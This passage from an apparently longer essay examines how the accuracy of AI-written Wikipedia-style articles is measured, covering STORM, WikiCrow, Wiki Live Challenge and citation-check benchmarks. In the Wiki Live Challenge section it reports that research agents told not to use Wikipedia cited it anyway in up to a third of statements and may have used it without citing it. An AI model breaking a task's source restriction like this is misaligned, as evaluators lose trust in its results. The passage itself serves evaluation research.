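The difference in article length also makes the percentages harder to compare. Checking ten claims per article covers one claim per 200 words of LLMpedia but only one per 740 words of Grokipedia. The instructions did not tell the model to choose claims from throughout the article, so it may have chosen the more prominent ones. A short article can also end before its author runs out of well-known facts. If both encyclopedias made the same number of claims per word, an average Grokipedia article would contain about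 eight times as many refuted claims as an LLMpedia article, but also more than three times as many supported ones. Asking both systems for 2,000 words would make the comparison easier.

Finally, the 1,000 subjects are among the best documented in the world. The same model with the same settings had a true rate of 68.4% on random Wikipedia subjects, almost 18 points lower than on these. A better test of whether closeness to Wikipedia helps or harms accuracy would compare similar and dissimilar articles from one encyclopedia, matched by subject and length.

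### Researching an article from scratch

A system that retrieves sources can write about subjects it never encountered in training. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced STORM, which does most of its work in the research stage, before it writes. It first finds Wikipedia articles on related subjects and uses their tables of contents to choose several perspectives, such as that of an event planner for an article on an opening ceremony. For each perspective, a model plays a writer who asks up to five questions, and another copy of the model answers them from web searches. STORM then drafts an outline and writes each section from the sources it has collected, about 100 per article.

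Shao and colleagues built a test set called FreshWiki to limit leakage from training data. They took the 100 most-edited English Wikipedia pages of each month from February 2022 to September 2023 and kept the better ones. They chose heavily edited pages over newly created ones because new pages are usually short and poor, but many of the resulting subjects were not new. The set includes the town of Lahaina in Hawaii and the drummer Taylor Hawkins, and people had written about both for years.

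The search excluded the Wikipedia article that STORM was supposed to write but could return other Wikipedia pages. In its article on the 2022 explosion on the Crimean Bridge, STORM cited Wikipedia's page about the bridge but wrongly stated that the bridge was completed in June 2020. According to that page, freight trains began using the bridge then, and a passenger train had crossed it in December 2019.

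Retrieval made the articles more complete. Articles that GPT-4 wrote from memory included 5.1% of the people, places and other named things in the human-written Wikipedia versions, while STORM's, which were written with retrieval, included 14.1%. These figures measure overlap with Wikipedia, so they don't show whether the rest of an article was true.

Shao and colleagues used a small model, Mistral 7B, to check STORM's citations, and it classified 84.8% of sentences as supported. One of the researchers read the sentences marked unsupported in ten articles. The most common actual error was a false connection between pieces of information, ahead of inaccurate paraphrase and irrelevant sources. For example, STORM's article on Lahaina said that religion had remained the most important aspect of life in the town throughout its history, but the cited source was about religion in Hawaii and did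 not mention Lahaina.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors noticed the same fault when they compared STORM's articles on 20 subjects with those of a simpler system that also searched the web. They rated STORM's articles better organized, at 4.00 against 3.25 out of 7, but about equally verifiable, at 3.80 against 3.85. Their comments included 11 complaints about irrelevant or unrelated material. STORM had gathered more sources than the simpler system, so it had more facts to restate but also more chances to connect them wrongly.

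Combining sources can also leave contradictions in an article. STORM's article on Hawkins describes his sister Heather as younger in one paragraph and older two paragraphs later, with a citation each time. At least one of the statements must be false, but a checker that compared each statement only with its cited source could pass both.

### Gene articles compared with Wikipedia

In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) had specialists compare machine-written articles with Wikipedia's. Their system, PaperQA2, searches scientific papers, has a model summarize the relevant passages, follows citations to further papers, and writes an answer with references. For each human gene, a program called WikiCrow runs PaperQA2 four times to cover the gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, then adds an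 overview.

The team generated articles on 240 genes and drew statements from these and from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes. Four specialists graded 375 statements without knowing where each came from.

| Specialists' verdict | WikiCrow (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0 | 61.5 |
| No citation | 3.5 | 13.6 |
| Cited but not supported | 13.5 | 24.9 |

These percentages measure how well the articles cite their sources. The specialists were instructed to judge whether a statement was correct according to its citation, "not if the statement is globally correct". A true sentence without a reference therefore counted against Wikipedia. Excluding uncited statements, the figures are 86.1% and 71.2%.

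Some citations were only misplaced or too broad, such as a link to a database's front page. Skarlinski and colleagues counted 10 of these for WikiCrow and 16 for Wikipedia. If the statements with these citations and one that the team considered trivial count as supported, the figures rise to about 93% for WikiCrow and 82% for Wikipedia. WikiCrow still does better, with reasoning or support problems in 12 of its 171 gradable statements, compared with 26 of Wikipedia's 169.

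The rules also discouraged synthesis. If a reader had to combine data from a cited database to confirm a statement, the specialists were to mark it as incorrect. They were to do the same if a specific statement was true but not explicit in its source, unless it was common knowledge among undergraduates. WikiCrow's 83.0% therefore mainly measures how well it found and restated published findings.

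The choice of genes also limits the result. The team drew its sample from the 3,639 genes that had Wikipedia articles longer than a stub, out of about 19,000 human genes that encode proteins. WikiCrow worked from research papers rather than the Wikipedia articles, so it had no starting text, but someone had already found enough literature on each gene to write an article. WikiCrow would be most useful for the other 15,000 or so genes, where the literature is probably thinner and accuracy could be lower.

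Another experiment in the same study comes closer to testing new claims. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 look for contradictions between a claim in one paper and the rest of the literature. Often no source will have pointed out the contradiction, so the system has to work it out. Specialists who read the system's reasoning agreed with 70% of the 100 contradictions they reviewed. In a second test, specialists judged 30 claims from the same passages without seeing the system's reasoning. They agreed with the system 60% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. The system's 70% and 60% aren't directly comparable with the 83.0%, but both suggest that it was less reliable at comparing findings than at reporting them.

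### Tests on newer articles

*Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts small units of information from web documents, arranges them under headings, and writes an article from them, linking every sentence to the units it used. The paper reports that the resulting articles are more informative and reliable than those from earlier methods. Such links would make it easier to label claims, since a sentence linked to one unit is probably a restatement and a sentence linked to several may be a synthesis.

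*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial research agents on 100 subjects whose Wikipedia articles were created between March and December 2025. All were "Good Articles", meaning they had passed a review by Wikipedia's editors. This is a stricter test of new subjects than FreshWiki. The agents were told not to use Wikipedia, but nothing blocked them from doing so.

The table gives the share of Wikipedia's facts that each agent's article included, the share of its statements that conflicted with Wikipedia, the share that their own citations supported, and the share that cited the forbidden article.

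| Agent | Wikipedia facts included (%) | Conflicts with Wikipedia (%) | Supported by citation (%) | Cites the forbidden article (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8 | 7.8 | 41.7 | 14.7 |
| Perplexity | 29.2 | 7.7 | 28.3 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8 | 7.6 | 67.0 | 23.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 57.4 | 0.8 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 67.6 | 0.1 |
| Grok | 20.7 | 11.4 | 60.6 | 0.0 |

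Wang and colleagues removed statements that cited the forbidden article before counting the facts each system included. Even so, the three agents that cited the article most often also included the most facts and conflicted with Wikipedia the least of the 11 systems tested. They may have used the article for other statements without citing it. Or they may just be better at searching, and so find both the Wikipedia article and other good sources. Running them again with the article blocked would show which explanation is right.

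No agent included a third of the facts. On an article about parasitic ants, all of them included the general definitions but missed exact figures such as gene counts. The agents tended to do better on subjects with more page views. Wang and colleagues attributed this to information about popular subjects being easier to find. However, an agent got no credit for a true fact that Wikipedia's editors had left out.

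Perplexity's support figure of 28.3% may be low because Perplexity cites only some of the pages it retrieves, and paywalls blocked some of the checks. Wang and colleagues treat support as a supplementary measure.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives a model only an article's title and a section heading, and asks it to write the section. The test favors less popular subjects and filters out articles that the model appears to have memorized. It reports scores on rubrics that a model helped develop, not the share of claims that are true. The same setup would suit an accuracy audit, because a model that does well on such subjects is less likely to be reciting an article.

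### Training text with and without a seed

Developers face the same choice when they use models to make training text. They can have a model rephrase human-written documents, using each one as a seed, or have it write new documents from a prompt with only a subject and a format. The usual way to compare the two methods is to train a model on each kind of text and see which model scores higher on benchmarks.

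That comparison does not measure whether the text is true. Rephrased text could raise benchmark scores through variety alone, as Allen-Zhu and Li's results with reworded biographies suggest. Text written from prompts could contain more errors and still lead to higher scores by teaching skills that the benchmarks test. It would be more useful to have one model write about the same subjects with and without a seed, and to check the claims in both versions against evidence other than the seed.

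### Scores where no reference exists

A system's score with a seed is weak evidence of how accurate it would be without one. Much of its accuracy may come from the people who wrote the seed, as with the hypothetical System X, which scored 90% while getting fewer than half of its new claims right. Removing the seed also changes the task, because the system must then decide which facts matter and whether two records concern the same person. LLMpedia's results show that even without a seed, a score on famous subjects is a poor predictor of accuracy on ordinary ones. How much accuracy other systems would lose without a seed is unknown, because neither the LLMpedia nor the WikiCrow study ran the same system on the same subjects with and without an existing article.

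Missing references create the opposite problem, where good work can look bad. Suppose two systems each write 100 claims about Marwick from scattered records. Each correctly restates 40 facts and adds 60 claims of its own. Of these additions, 54 are true for the first system and only 10 for the second. The reference collection doesn't cover most of the added claims.

| | First system | Second system |
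|---|---|---|
| Restated claims, all supported | 40 | 40 |
| New claims supported | 6 | 6 |
| New claims refuted | 1 | 1 |
| New claims true but unverifiable | 48 | 4 |
| New claims false and unverifiable | 5 | 49 |
| True rate (%) | 46 | 46 |
| Precision (%) | 98 | 98 |
| Actual accuracy (%) | 94 | 50 |

An ordinary audit could not distinguish the two systems. It would also rank both far below a third system that wrote only the 40 restated claims, since that system's true rate would be 100%. A developer who used the true rate to choose between versions would therefore favor systems that avoid new claims. Precision would not reveal the second system's invented claims.

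A faulty citation can also make a true claim look unsupported. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests agents on investment research, could not verify 10–20% of claims from their citations. One report correctly stated that Synopsys had acquired Ansys for $35 billion, but this claim fails a citation check because the cited web page never existed. A claim in another report fails because it gives the wrong month for the end of an investigation, although the government page it cites is real.

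Looking for better evidence takes a lot of time. *DeepFact* (2026) found that a single difficult claim in a research report could take hours to check, and that a report could contain hundreds of claims. Specialists with doctoral-level training worked more slowly and made more mistakes on a neighboring topic within language-model research than on their own.

Evaluators can check a claim drawn from data by repeating the work instead of looking for a text that states the result. *Kosmos* (2025), which presents an AI system for scientific research, grades three kinds of claims differently. For a claim from data analysis, evaluators run a separate analysis and record whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is inconclusive. For a claim about the literature, they search published work. For an interpretation, they judge only whether it follows from the results in the report. An evaluator using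 this scheme could recalculate Marwick's age in 1902 from the two records and mark it as supported, even if no one had written it down.
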